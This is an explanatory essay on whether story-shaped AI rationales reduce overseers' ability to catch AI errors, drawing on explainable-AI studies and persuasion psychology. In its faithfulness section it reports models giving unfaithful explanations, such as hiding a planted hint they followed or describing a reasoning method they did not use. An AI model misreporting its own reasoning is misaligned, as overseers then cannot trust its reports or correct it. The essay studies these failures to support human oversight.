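# Story-shaped AI explanations and their effect on human oversight

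## What a story-shaped explanation is, and what an overseer has to judge

AI systems often give reasons along with their answers. Loan-scoring software can pass its result to a language model, which writes a paragraph explaining the score, and chatbots usually justify their advice unprompted. A story-shaped explanation is a justification that arranges facts as connected events or causes leading to the conclusion, with or without characters. Many designers favour this form because readers find it easy to follow. That ease also raises a concern about human oversight, in which a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Psychologists have long found that stories persuade partly by reducing the urge to argue back, and a reviewer who argues back less may miss more of the system's mistakes.

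### One rejection, written three ways

Suppose a foundation screens grant proposals with an AI system and leaves the final word to a programme officer. For one proposal the officer might see a recommendation alone, which some studies call the black-box condition:

> Reject.

The system could also attach its reasons as a list:

> Reject.
> 1. The team's last project lost its only statistician in its second year.
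> 2. That project finished fourteen months late.
> 3. The new proposal relies on the same kind of analysis.
> 4. The new proposal names no statistician.

Or it could turn them into a story:

> I recommend rejecting this proposal. The team's last project lost its only statistician in its second year. With nobody to run the analysis, the work stalled and the project finished fourteen months late. The new proposal relies on the same kind of analysis and names no statistician, so it will stall the same way.

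The list and the story contain the same four facts. The story also claims that the departure stalled the work, that the stall made the project late, and that the same will happen to the new project. An officer reading the list might wonder whether something else caused the delay, such as a late ethics approval. The story already gives the departure as the cause, though the file may contain no evidence for that.

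This makes story form hard to study, because comparing the story with the list changes both the arrangement of the facts and the number of claims. A fairer control would add the three causal claims to the list, in scrambled order. Comparing the story with the verdict alone is an even weaker test, since any difference could come from giving reasons at all.

Other features of an explanation can change without affecting whether it is a story. Joining the four list items into sentences would make them prose but not a story. Either version could be padded to a page. A line about data sitting untouched on a departed colleague's laptop would add vividness. Replacing "will stall" with "may stall" would lower the confidence, and a list can be worded as confidently as a story. Any of these features might sway a reader, so researchers who change several at once cannot attribute the result to story form.

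Published studies seldom keep them apart, partly because "narrative" has both a strict and a loose meaning in the field. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, use the strict one. They require a narrative to have continuous structure, cause and effect, fluent language and varied vocabulary, unlike a "description", which merely puts scores into sentences. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) makes the same distinction. Cedro and Martens illustrate it with a credit decision and the output of SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Their description lists five scores in order of size. In their narrative, the loan amount pushes toward a bad rating, the applicant's age pushes the other way, and smaller factors decide the outcome.

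They also offer a test for story structure, which is to shuffle the sentences. If their order matters, shuffling should sharply raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In the credit example, perplexity rose by 52% for the narrative and 40% for the description. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is modest and comes from one shuffle of each text. Even the strict definition mixes story with style, because two of its four properties, fluency and varied vocabulary, belong to good prose of any kind.

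In the loose sense, a narrative explanation is any explanation in words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a threshold, and they call all the accompanying explanations narrative. One of their "neutral" narratives is a numbered list of factors such as occupation and education. For the "extreme" version, they asked for propaganda and logical fallacies, and one result reads like a campaign speech. The conditions differ in persuasive tone, so the study provides little evidence about story form in the narrower sense.

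### What the overseer does with the reasons

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or grade an AI system's output. The programme officer approves decisions one at a time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls this role the human-in-the-loop, meaning someone who can override the AI's recommendation. Other overseers grade outputs, and developers use the grades to train the model further. Others judge disputed questions after hearing one AI adviser argue for an answer (consultancy) or two argue for opposing answers (debate).

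All of them read a rationale, meaning the reasons an AI system gives for its output, whether or not those reasons caused it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the output. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the causal factors behind the output. Plausibility is a separate property, so a rationale can be very plausible but barely faithful.

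Some systems use one model to make a prediction and another to explain it. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, trained a conventional classifier, then gave GPT-4 the case, the classifier's prediction and a table of SHAP values. The prompt asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made that prediction. Over 90% of the general audience they surveyed found the stories convincing. Readers also answered comprehension questions about the credit model correctly more often with the stories than with SHAP plots. But GPT-4 had made none of the predictions it was explaining. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes a similar arrangement in research on human choices as "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator".

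The narrator often adds the part that makes the text a story. Cedro and Martens's credit narrative has the model "start" with the loan amount before age pulls the assessment back. SHAP values are shares of a total and have no order in time, so the sequence comes from the writer. *How good is my story?* (2024) raises the related problem that language models writing such narratives add assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values.

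A language model that explains its own answer might seem safer, since predictor and narrator are then the same system. The evidence here concerns chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four criteria for faithfulness, which carry over easily to the grant case:

- Causal relevance: if the missing statistician mattered, then reversing that fact should be able to change the verdict.
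- Causal dependence: the verdict should hang on the stated reasons. It fails this test if the system rejected the proposal because of the applicant's university and found the reasons afterwards.
- Completeness: no critical cause should be missing from the account.
- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning. The paper treats this one less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

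*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, that information bypasses the steps, which may look just as good. Barez and colleagues describe a simple example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as a schoolchild would.

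The most common test plants a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits to it. In results that Barez and colleagues review, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, admitted using the hint about 25% and 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count in the same study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of the answer texts, so a reviewer who reads only the answers would miss many of these mentions.

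None of this means that every rationale is made up. Barez and colleagues repeat a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and results vary widely by model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) checked whether each reasoning step was necessary to the answer in 16 leading models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks.

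An overseer with access to the system can test a rationale by changing the input. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they predict what happens next. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 tries. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled it, and renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. The researchers also caution that their pipeline's written explanations are often compelling and that many are probably wrong in part. For the grant, the equivalent test would be to add a statistician to the proposal and run it again.

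How much faithfulness matters depends on the overseer's job. An unfaithful rationale may still contain enough true facts to settle the case at hand, and an officer who checks them can decide well. But an officer who wants to know whether the system will treat the next proposal sensibly needs to know what caused its output.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The concern about story-shaped explanations runs together several claims that need separate evidence.

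1. Stories lower counterarguing, the production of objections to a message while taking it in. One proposed reason is transportation, or absorption in the story.
2. AI rationales take story form often enough for this to matter.
3. Overseers who read such rationales catch fewer of the AI's errors than they would if the same reasons came in another form.
4. Training favours such rationales, because the people or models that grade outputs prefer them.
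5. Some review procedures prevent the harm.

Inferring the third claim from the first is a large step. A person absorbed in a novel has no duty to find fault with it, whereas a programme officer reading four sentences about a statistician has the file open and a job that requires scepticism.

The second claim is also less obvious than it looks. Martens and colleagues got stories because they asked for them. Marusich and colleagues' neutral prompt asked only for an explanation, and their published samples, paragraphs adding up favourable factors for a student and the numbered list for an earner, have little plot. The fourth claim has a clear mechanism, since a grader who cannot see what caused an answer can only reward reasons that sound right. But that mechanism does not show whether graders prefer stories in particular.

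### Counting what the overseer catches

The third claim needs a measure, and several in use would miss the harm. Reliance is how often people follow the AI's recommendation. Overreliance is following the recommendation when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Discernment is the gap between how often people follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the probability of following the AI and the ability to tell its good signals from its bad ones.

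Measuring reliance by how often people agree with the AI can mislead, because that figure goes up whether the extra agreement is with good advice or bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported it.

Accuracy can mislead as well, for a reason that a little algebra brings out. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a final decision is correct in two situations: the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f_right the rate at which people follow right advice, and f_wrong the rate at which they follow wrong advice. When there are only two options, so that overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one,

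accuracy = a × f_right + (1 − a) × (1 − f_wrong)

In a hypothetical case, the programme officer's AI is right 70% of the time, and adding a story to its verdicts makes the officer follow them more often.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with story |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (f_right) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Follows wrong advice (f_wrong) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Discernment | 25 points | 18 points |
| Reliance | 72.5% | 79.6% |
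| Accuracy | 69.5% | 69.4% |

With the verdict alone, accuracy is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.695. With the story it is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.694. Over a thousand proposals the officer overrules 35 fewer good recommendations and lets through 36 more bad ones. If those mistakes cost the same, the story has changed almost nothing. If the foundation employs the officer to catch the AI's errors, it now catches 99 of 300 where it used to catch 135. (In both columns the foundation would do slightly better by accepting every recommendation, which would give it 70%.)

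Whether the effects cancel depends on how accurate the AI is. The officer's accuracy stays the same when f_wrong rises by a/(1 − a) times as much as f_right, which is about 2.3 times for an AI that is right 70% of the time and nine times for one that is right 90% of the time. With the more accurate AI, the same shift in the officer's behaviour would raise accuracy by 3.3 points. The same loss of vigilance can therefore appear to improve accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on which AI the experimenters used.

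Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker hypothetical, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations and catch every AI error, while with the second they follow 90% and catch none.

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) followed right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so f_wrong was 60.0% and 62.3%. This second difference could easily be noise, and the paper warns against reading the contrast as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The standard error is also about 60% larger for the wrong-advice estimate than for the right-advice estimate. A reasonably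 accurate AI gives experimenters few errors to study, so they tend to measure overreliance least precisely, even though it is what an overseer's employer most needs to know.

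## Psychology experiments on stories and counterarguing

The claim that stories lower counterarguing comes from experiments with short stories, advertisements and health campaigns. Much of that research builds on a metaphor from 1993, when the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) turned the metaphor into a theory and a questionnaire. It defined transportation as a melding of attention, imagery and feeling, in which all of a reader's mental capacities focus on the events of the story. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room and, more importantly for persuasion, may not recall facts that contradict the story.

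### Why an absorbed reader might object less

Green and Brock start from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving takes a second, effortful step. If anything interrupts that step, the reader keeps believing the claim.

Absorption in a story could interrupt counterarguing by using up attention. Picturing a scene and following a plot take mental effort, which leaves readers less for recalling contrary facts and comparing them with the text. Someone enjoying the story may also not want to stop and check it.

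Stories can also hide an attempt to persuade. People who feel pushed to change their minds tend to resist, a reaction psychologists call reactance, usually by thinking up counterarguments. A leaflet listing reasons to give up smoking can provoke this reaction, while a film about a smoker may not. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) explains that absorbed viewers do not notice the attempt to persuade them, so they never begin to resist it. Many stories also imply a lesson without stating it, which leaves the audience with no stated claim to argue against.

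A reader who grows attached to a character may also come to trust them like a friend, and may accept claims from them that would have seemed doubtful in a brochure.

Green and Brock also proposed that a story can persuade without reducing counterarguing, because a vivid story can resemble direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Coherence and ease of reading might also make a story convincing even when readers aren't absorbed in it. A change in readers' attitudes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they scrutinized the story less, so experimenters have to measure objections separately.

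The theory departs from the dual-process models that dominated persuasion research before 2000. In those models, persuasion depends on how much a person thinks about a message. People with the motive and ability to think hard weigh the arguments, so only strong arguments persuade them. Everyone else relies on shortcuts, such as whether an expert is speaking. Green and Brock argue that an absorbed reader may also be thinking hard, but about the story. A person weighing an argument draws on their own opinions and knowledge, whereas a transported reader focuses only on the story. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) describes the result as lasting persuasion "without careful evaluation of arguments". If that is right, the quality of the arguments inside a story should matter little.

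### Green and Brock's experiments

Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements that readers rated from 1 to 7, for a total score of 15 to 105. Eleven are general, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended". The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular people or things in the story. Scores barely correlated with how much people enjoy thinking (r = .09, which could easily be chance). This fits the view that absorption differs from weighing arguments.

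Most of the experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. To check the scale, Green and Brock wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. Among 38 students, the murder story scored 74 on average and the clown story scored 62.

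In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates read the murder story, laid out either as a newspaper report or as fiction from a literary magazine. They then answered questions about beliefs that the story implies but never states, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. The more absorbed half of the readers thought violence more likely (p = .05) and leaned towards restricting patients (p = .07). The fact or fiction label changed neither absorption nor beliefs, although about a third of the readers could not correctly say afterwards which label they had seen. When Green and Brock excluded those readers, they found a few differences in belief, but the direction was inconsistent, with fiction readers holding the more story-consistent belief in the first experiment and non-fiction readers in the second.

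This experiment failed to measure counterarguing. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to list the thoughts they had while reading, then sorting these into thoughts for and against the message. Here people wrote things like "Horrifying", which are neither.

For their second experiment, with 69 undergraduates, Green and Brock invented a task. After answering all the other questions, readers went back through the story and circled every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. Green and Brock called these Pinocchios. The more absorbed readers circled 4.13 on average, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed.

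That is a large gap, and it is the finding closest to the worry about overseers. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Green and Brock did not control who became absorbed. The cause could run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to get lost in a story. They did randomly assign students to imagine themselves as the older sister, simply pay attention, or look for words too hard for a nine-year-old. These instructions made no reliable difference to the number of circles, but they had also shifted absorption only slightly. Several of the students looking for hard words said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten their task.

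The story also contained no planted errors, so each circle marks only a suspected error. We can't tell from these data whether the absorbed readers missed real mistakes or raised fewer false alarms.

The third experiment, with 274 people, again found the links between absorption and beliefs. The fourth, with 258, used a different story, about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an ice island. This time the reading instructions did reduce absorption, and story-consistent beliefs fell too. Because the experimenters controlled the instructions, this result is better evidence that absorption causes belief change, but it adds no further evidence about spotting errors.

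### How large the effects are

Several meta-analyses have since compared readers who became more absorbed in a story with readers who became less so. Van Laer and colleagues gathered 132 effect sizes from 76 articles and found that this absorption, called transportation, correlated at .26 with story-consistent beliefs, .44 with attitudes and .31 with intentions. Its correlation with critical thoughts was −.20, so differences in absorption account for about 4% of the variation in those thoughts. Tukachinsky and Tokunaga found a similar average correlation of .32 with beliefs, attitudes and intentions in 2013, according to Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled 63 effects from 25 studies and found a correlation of −.131 between engagement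 with a story and resistance to its message.

Like the false-note result, these correlations don't show which way the cause runs. They also can't predict what would happen if a writer turned a list of reasons into a story. Testing that requires giving some people a story and others a message in another form. Ratcliff and Sun found nine experiments that did this and measured resistance, with 15 effects in total. On average, stories produced less resistance than the other messages, by 0.213 standard deviations (d = 0.213). If resistance follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen story reader would resist less than a randomly chosen reader of the other message about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Xu and colleagues quote a similarly small figure from the same meta-analysis for counterarguing alone (r = −.13).

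The size of the persuasive effect depends heavily on what the story is compared with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, measured how much stories persuade people compared with no relevant message. They pooled 37 results for beliefs (r = .17) and 40 for attitudes (r = .19), with more than 7,000 people in each set. Oschatz and Marker found 14 experiments that compared a single story with a non-story message, such as a brochure giving reasons and evidence, and measured the effect both immediately and later. They included only these. The table converts Braddock and Dillard's correlations to d to put both sets of results on the same scale.

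| Comparison | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story against no relevant message (Braddock and Dillard) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Story against non-story message, measured at once (Oschatz and Marker) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The beliefs column matters most for oversight because an overseer's verdict is closest to a belief. A belief describes how things are, an attitude is a judgement for or against something, and an intention is a willingness to act. The programme officer in the grant example has to judge whether the new project will stall, regardless of how they feel about the team. Oschatz and Marker found no advantage for stories over other messages in their effect on beliefs.

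That null result comes from only five studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small effect remains possible. In later follow-ups the estimate was 0.11, again not distinguishable from zero. Braddock and Dillard's larger figure for beliefs is compatible with the null result because it compares people who read a story with people who read nothing on the topic, and any informative message should change beliefs relative to that group.

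Oschatz and Marker also tested whether transportation explains the persuasive advantage of stories. Receiving a story instead of another message raised transportation by 0.21, and transportation raised persuasion by 0.05. Multiplying the two gives an effect through transportation of about 0.01, compared with 0.13 by all other routes, so over nine-tenths of the advantage came from something other than measured transportation. They note that the test had little statistical power, so the exact split is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to treat transportation as the main cause.

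The effects of stories vary a lot around the averages. Xu and colleagues describe a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Shen, Sheer and Li, in which stories had an average advantage of only r = .06. O'Keefe and Hoeken later reanalysed those data and estimated that a new study's result would probably fall between −.11 and .24. A campaigner who swaps a plain message for a story could easily make it less persuasive.

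Comparisons with statistics are even less favourable to stories. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found an overall advantage for stories, but mixed evidence when the alternative was statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis written with health campaigns in mind, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. For environmental messages, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised both perceived risk and intention to act. Perceived risk is arguably a belief, so statistics may not always influence beliefs more than stories do.

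Differences in emotional engagement may explain some of the disagreement. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that statistics persuade more than anecdotes when emotional engagement is low, for example because the threat is mild, the topic is not health or the outcome affects other people. All three are true when a programme officer reads about a stranger's late project.

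### Whether stories switch off scrutiny

An average drop in resistance does not show that people stop evaluating what they read, because a story might just put them in a good mood about the product. In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker separated these explanations by varying the quality of the facts. If stories make people think more positively, they should make both strong and weak facts more persuasive. If stories disrupt people's ability to evaluate facts, they should make weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive, because readers overlook how weak or strong the facts are.

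A press release, *Facts and stories* (2019), describes the three experiments. In the first, 397 American adults read about an invented phone called Moonstone. A strong fact was that the phone could survive a fall of up to 30 feet, and a weak one was that it could survive a fall of up to 3 feet. Half read the facts alone and half read them in a story. The story made the weak facts more persuasive and the strong facts less persuasive. The second experiment repeated this with 389 people and had similar results. In the third, 293 people in a laboratory read about an invented flu medicine and could leave an email address to learn more. Among those who read strong facts alone, 34% left an address, compared with 18% of those who read the same facts in a story.

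The email result is a useful addition because people dislike giving out their addresses, but it is imprecise. If the participants split evenly into four groups, each percentage is based on about 73 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

These experiments come closest in this literature to measuring discernment. If an AI's right recommendations came with strong facts and its wrong ones with weak facts, an overseer who reacted to stories as the Moonstone readers did would follow right advice less often and wrong advice more often. Both changes would lower the overseer's accuracy, however accurate the AI was. But the strength of the facts may not track whether the AI is right. An AI can support a wrong recommendation with facts that sound strong, and Krause and Rucker's readers had no way to check whether the phone would really survive the fall.

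A German experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories*, Schreiner, Appel and colleagues had 82 undergraduates each read four stories of roughly 600 to 800 words. In each story, a character made an unpopular claim and gave three reasons for it. In one, a couple at a petrol station overhear people discussing whether smoothies are unhealthy. Other students had rated the reasons in advance, which gave the researchers a strong set and a weak set for each claim. Half of the stories ran in order. The researchers scrambled the others to disrupt the plot, but kept the paragraph with the arguments in fourth place out of five.

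Readers moved towards the claim in every condition, and strong reasons moved them slightly further than weak ones (d = 0.12). Strength mattered most to people who had been sceptical beforehand and to readers deeply absorbed in an intact story. Among readers of the intact story, more absorption went with more agreement when the reasons were strong, but made no detectable difference when they were weak. If absorption switched off scrutiny, absorbed readers should have been more likely to accept weak reasons. The researchers also found no role for working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time. If stories persuade by using up attention, readers with less working memory should have been easier to persuade. The evidence for the key interaction is fragile, because the link between absorption and agreement only just reached significance (p = .04) in a small sample.

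The scrambled stories provide a rare test of story structure with the content held constant, much like the sentence-shuffling test that Cedro and Martens propose for AI explanations. Scrambling clearly lowered transportation, or absorption in the story (d = 0.44), but had no significant overall effect on attitudes. The scrambled versions kept the same characters and scenes, so this result does not rule out that stories persuade better than plain lists.

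The placement of the arguments may explain why the two teams disagree. Schreiner and colleagues put all three reasons in one paragraph of conversation that had little to do with the plot, so readers could weigh them much as they would in an essay. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, tested placement directly in a series of experiments on advertisements. Grouping the arguments together inside a story led readers to think about them more, without making the story less absorbing. If this explanation is right, readers are most at risk when the evidence is spread through the plot, as it usually is in a story-shaped rationale. In the grant example, the lost statistician and the late finish are both the evidence and the events.

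Fiction can also fail to persuade when its claims are weakly supported. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that conspiracy-themed fiction did not change its readers' beliefs, and suggests that sceptical readers may need strong arguments before a story can persuade them.

### The same story in front of three audiences

Xu and colleagues tested whether a single story would lower counterarguing in different groups of people. They wrote a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find good, affordable childcare, and compared it with a 521-word argument that supported the same policies as the story but had no characters or plot. They gave the two texts to a sample of adults chosen to resemble the US population, to state legislators, and to users of Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Participants rated their own counterarguing and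 transportation on scales from 1 to 7.

| Sample | People analysed | Counterarguing: story / plain | Transportation: story / plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 1,747 | 3.05 / 2.83 | 5.07 / 5.21 |
| State legislators | 297 | 3.45 / 2.93 | 4.81 / 4.82 |
| Prolific users | 500 | 2.63 / 2.73 | 5.30 / 4.95 |

The story increased counterarguing in the national sample and among the legislators. Only the Prolific users found the story more absorbing than the plain text, and their small drop in counterarguing could be due to chance. This raises a concern about the wider literature, because most experiments on persuasion by stories have used students or online volunteers, who may be the people most likely to respond as the theory predicts.

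The story persuaded some of the adults who had opposed the policies, even though people in the national sample argued with it more. It made the legislators less willing to promote the policies, a drop that apparently came from Republicans who already disliked them. Counterarguing can evidently increase whether a story persuades people or backfires.

These results call for caution, partly because Xu and colleagues tested only one pair of texts on one topic. They removed anyone who spent under 20 seconds on the text, which cut the national sample by a third but the Prolific sample by only 5%. The Prolific study took place in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. The questions may also have measured something broader than counterarguing. Among the legislators, the answers correlated at −.88 with support for the policies, so those who reported arguing back were very nearly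 the same people who disagreed.

Even so, the legislators are the closest to professional overseers of anyone studied in this research. They have authority over the matter, many were dealing with a pending childcare bill, and they objected more to the story than to the plain text. Their objections may have come from party loyalty or worries about cost rather than a search for errors. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that story form reduces objections in every reader.

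### Readers with a reason to check

No experiment described so far asked readers to find mistakes and then counted how many they missed. The messages were about cancer screening, smoothies, phones and childcare, and all but two of Oschatz and Marker's studies concerned health. Researchers chose these topics because they wanted to know how to change minds, and they measured success by how far people moved towards the message, which doesn't distinguish readers misled by a bad argument from readers convinced by a good one.

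The readers also had little at stake. Green and Brock's students took part for course credit and had no decision to make after reading the story. Van Laer and colleagues note that people sometimes read stories for information, and suggest that personal relevance may prompt readers to evaluate a story carefully and have more critical thoughts. An overseer reads for information by definition, but the consequences often fall on someone else, such as the grant applicant. The students told to look for hard words forgot their task, so instructions alone may not keep people critical. However, those students were reading a gripping account of a murder, and nobody had asked them to doubt it.

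The texts in these experiments also differ from AI rationales. The rationale in the grant example is too short to take much of the officer's attention. It opens with "I recommend rejecting this proposal", so the attempt to persuade is obvious. The departed statistician is barely a character, and the officer has no reason to grow fond of anyone. Each way that absorption could reduce counterarguing is therefore weak or missing. Longer and more vivid rationales would bring some of them back, and a developer can get such rationales by prompting a model for a story. But if short rationales like the one in the grant example do lead people to miss errors, transportation is probably not the reason. More likely, the causal links make the verdict seem to follow from the facts, which would not require the reader to be absorbed.

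## Experiments on why coherent accounts seem true

If people treat facts that fit together as a sign that an account is true, a four-sentence rationale could mislead readers without absorbing them. Psychologists have studied this tendency in jurors, doctors and forecasters, often with materials too dry to absorb anyone.

### Jurors and the order of the evidence

Evidence at a trial usually arrives out of order. Each witness knows part of what happened, and perhaps nobody saw the crucial moment. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed that jurors make sense of the evidence by building a story, filling the gaps with what they know about how people behave. Jurors then learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits their story. Under this "story model", the verdict depends more directly on the story than on the evidence.

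If several stories are possible, jurors should accept the most coherent one. Coherence combines completeness (the story has all its parts, such as a motive), consistency (it doesn't contradict itself) and plausibility (it resembles things that happen). Jurors should also be more confident when no other story is as coherent.

Pennington and Hastie had already found that jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories. But those jurors might have chosen a verdict first and invented the story to justify it. To test whether stories cause verdicts, the two psychologists varied how easily a juror could build a story. In their experiment, 130 students listened to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order in which the witnesses had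 testified (witness order). The table gives the percentage of students who voted guilty.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same hundred sentences, so an ideal jury would convict equally often in each. The 47-point gap between the highest and lowest conviction rates is very unlikely to be due to chance, though if the groups were of equal size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 68 points.

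Story order made little difference when both sides used it. It helped a side when only that side used it, and an AI rationale is often in that position. In the grant example, the programme officer reads the case for rejection as a story, while anything in the proposal's favour is scattered through the file.

The students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. This fits the model badly, because two coherent stories should have left them less sure. Perhaps evidence in story order is simply easier to follow, and people mistake that ease for certainty.

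Order may have mattered more here than in Schreiner and colleagues' scrambled stories because Pennington and Hastie rearranged the evidence itself. Unlike the students, who couldn't rewind the tape during the experiment, an overseer has the protection of being able to reread a text.

The same two psychologists, Hastie and Pennington, later drew lessons for courts in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*. They warn that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference. They also watched four trial judges work through two of the psychologists' cases. The judges built stories too, but they knew what each verdict required and looked for evidence on those points. They spent more time than jurors on credibility and on the links between evidence and conclusions. Four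 judges are too few to establish much about judges in general, but the observation suggests that a programme officer who knows what would justify a rejection might be quicker to ask how anyone knows that the departure stalled the work.

### Added causes and the conjunction effect

A coherent account often contains more claims than a bare one, and each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. In probability theory this is the conjunction rule:

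P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

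Linda's description only makes her resemble a feminist, but other problems in the paper add a cause, as a story-shaped rationale does. In one, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling. When the list said he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive or cause tends to have this effect when it is reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious, as it is in the case of the lost statistician.

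In another problem, students judged whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly chose the second option. The error rate fell to 29% when the second option said that a different man was over 55. Each fact was as probable as before, so the causal link between age and heart attacks produced much of the error.

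Professionals make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group estimated, on average, a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated, on average, a 0.47% chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. In a separate study, doctors judged an unlikely symptom less likely than a combination of that symptom and a typical one in 91% of direct comparisons.

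Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking a new group to rate each statement separately, which left little reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the combination higher. A different objection is that reading about an invasion may have reminded the forecasters of a real route to a diplomatic break, in which case they were right to raise their estimate of the break. But they were still wrong, as a group, to rate the longer scenario above the shorter one.

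A rationale can help an overseer in the same way, by pointing out a risk they had overlooked. But the overseer should not trust it more just because it is a fuller account. The grant story adds three causal claims to the facts. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The verdict could still be right even if the story is false, because the proposal might deserve rejection for some other reason.

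Training in statistics helps when people can see both the simple and the detailed version of a claim. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the more detailed statement about Linda as more probable when they saw the two statements side by side. An overseer usually reads only the detailed version of an explanation, so nothing prompts them to compare it with a simpler one.

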